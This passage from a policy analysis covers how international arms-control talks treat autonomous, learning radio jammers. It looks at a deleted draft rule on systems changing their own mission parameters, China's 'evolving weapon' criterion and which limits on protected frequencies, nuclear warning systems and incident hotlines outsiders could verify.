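The chair's emphasis on capability raises a further problem, because a jammer may take off unable to bring down an aircraft and learn to do so an hour later. If a system counts as capable of everything it could learn, a broad learning algorithm might bring almost any jammer within the text. If it counts as capable only of what it has already learned, a jammer could move into the text's scope during a mission, after the people responsible had decided that the rules did not apply.

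### What happened to the rule on learning?

The 2025 draft had one provision aimed directly at online learning. States were to ensure that a system could not significantly change its own mission parameters, by real-time machine learning or otherwise, unless a person intervened.

This was a fairly practical limit. If the mission parameters included a list of frequencies and a maximum signal width, the jammer could learn freely within them but could not change either. The limit would not have prevented every harm, because in the invented mission where a jammer cut off a medical unit, the wider signal stayed within the approved maximum.

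On the last afternoon, Türkiye still referred to a paragraph about mission parameters, which it understood to permit autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised. A week later, France listed limits on a system's ability to change its own parameters among the elements missing from the final report. The group had therefore either removed the provision or greatly weakened it before adopting the text.

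The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep the July draft's requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It connected these requirements to the ban on using a system whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The law of armed conflict still applies without them, so removing them does not make an unpredictable jammer lawful. But an official who asks a manufacturer for evidence of predictability can no longer cite an agreed international text.

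Human Rights Watch says that the final report also narrowed the earlier drafts' references to all international law, and now refers only to international humanitarian law, another name for the law of armed conflict. This matters more for jammers than for most weapons, because many of the rules that protect civilian radio, including the ITU's, fall outside humanitarian law. Those rules still bind states, but the new text does not call for human control to ensure compliance with them.

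The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as military radars. Applied to jammers, this would allow a system to choose among air-defence radars but not to target a mobile-phone network that soldiers are using, because the network is military only through its use. This would be a sensible limit for a learning jammer, which may detect that a network is busy but not who depends on it. However, the ICRC wrote the proposal with weapon strikes in mind, and states did not restore the restriction in the July draft.

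### China's test of learning beyond expectation

China proposed a different approach to learning in a 2022 working paper, which repeated an idea from 2018. The paper listed five features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, they work without human control throughout a task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they evolve. Evolving meant that a device learns from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expected.

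The paper is usually understood to propose banning only weapons that have all five features. On that reading, the ban would cover almost no jammers. A jammer with a working off switch would fall outside the ban however it learns, and so would one that cannot kill. China could therefore support the ban without giving up any jammer it is likely to want.

The fifth feature is more interesting by itself because it addresses changes in behaviour rather than the human role at one moment. However, it is difficult to decide whose expectations count. Elliott and colleagues trained radars with three learning methods and the same reward, and got three different patterns of behaviour. None of these would have surprised engineers who expected only "better use of the spectrum", but two would have surprised engineers who had predicted a particular bandwidth. The test would therefore be easier to pass for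 a developer whose expectations were vague than for one who had set them out carefully.

States could improve the test by requiring developers to write down their expectations before a mission, such as a maximum power, a set of frequencies and a list of permitted signals. Measurements could then show whether a jammer had exceeded human expectation. The 2025 draft had a similar rule on mission parameters, and the expert group could revive that rule in 2027 without adopting the rest of China's definition.

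### Which rules could another country check?

An international rule on how a jammer learns would have one serious weakness, because an outsider who records the jammer's signals cannot tell a learned response from a programmed one. Checking compliance would require access to the software and training records. Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the report does not require states to share source code or training data, and other military powers are unlikely to be more willing to open their jammers to inspection.

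Rules about what a jammer transmits are easier to check, because the evidence reaches the victim's own receivers.

| Possible measure | Can a victim detect a breach? | Can it identify who was responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| No jamming on listed distress and safety frequencies | Yes, often with ordinary receivers | Usually the place, less often the owner |
| No interference with nuclear warning systems | Often, though faults and solar activity can look similar | Often, if the interference lasts long enough to trace |
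| A duty to answer reports of interference and stop | Yes, because nobody answers or the interference goes on | Yes, if the report reached the right government |
| No learning beyond approved limits during a mission | Hardly ever | No, without access to the software |

Protected frequencies are the strongest candidate for a rule. A military can program a fixed list into a filter, and the rule applies whether a person or a learned policy chose the signal. Two receivers can estimate a transmitter's position from the directions in which they detect it. At a distance of 200 kilometres, an error of 2 degrees gives an uncertainty of about 7 kilometres to either side, which may be enough to identify a military base but not to tell apart two drones flying near each other. Researchers at the University of Texas used a receiver on the International Space Station to trace interference with satellite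 navigation to an air base in Syria that Russian forces were using.

Governments would find it easiest to protect frequencies that have little military value, such as those for distress beacons. Protecting satellite navigation would benefit civilians most, but drones, bombs and missiles also use it, so few militaries would promise never to jam it. A limited rule could still allow jamming but require advance warning to pilots and mariners, restrict the area affected, or forbid broadcasting false positions near busy airports.

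**A ban on interference with nuclear warning** would cover fewer places but prevent a more dangerous mistake. It would go beyond the 1971 agreement, which requires only notification, and other nuclear states could join. But a state may not want to reveal which of its radars and links serve nuclear forces, particularly if the same radars direct conventional air defences. States could exchange a short list of protected sites, but an enemy might treat everything unlisted as open to interference.

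Attribution can also come too late. An investigation might take a week to establish which aircraft caused an outage, but the warning officers need an answer within minutes. A ban is therefore much more useful if the same agreement gives the victim someone to call during the outage.

**An incident hotline** can work even when nobody has established a breach. Under the 1989 procedure, which is a good model, one side reports interference, and the other checks its own activities and stops any that are responsible. One side might send a false report to get the other's jammer switched off at a useful moment, so a commander will want to check the report before giving the order. That check requires recent transmission logs from every jammer in the area, and if assembling them takes an hour, the hotline will be of little use in a crisis that lasts eight minutes.

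States could agree to pause jamming in the area while they check a report, perhaps no more than once a day so that repeated false reports could not disable a force. Neither side would be likely to accept this in an active war. It is more realistic for peacetime patrols and exercises, and a few governments could adopt it without waiting for consensus at the CCW.
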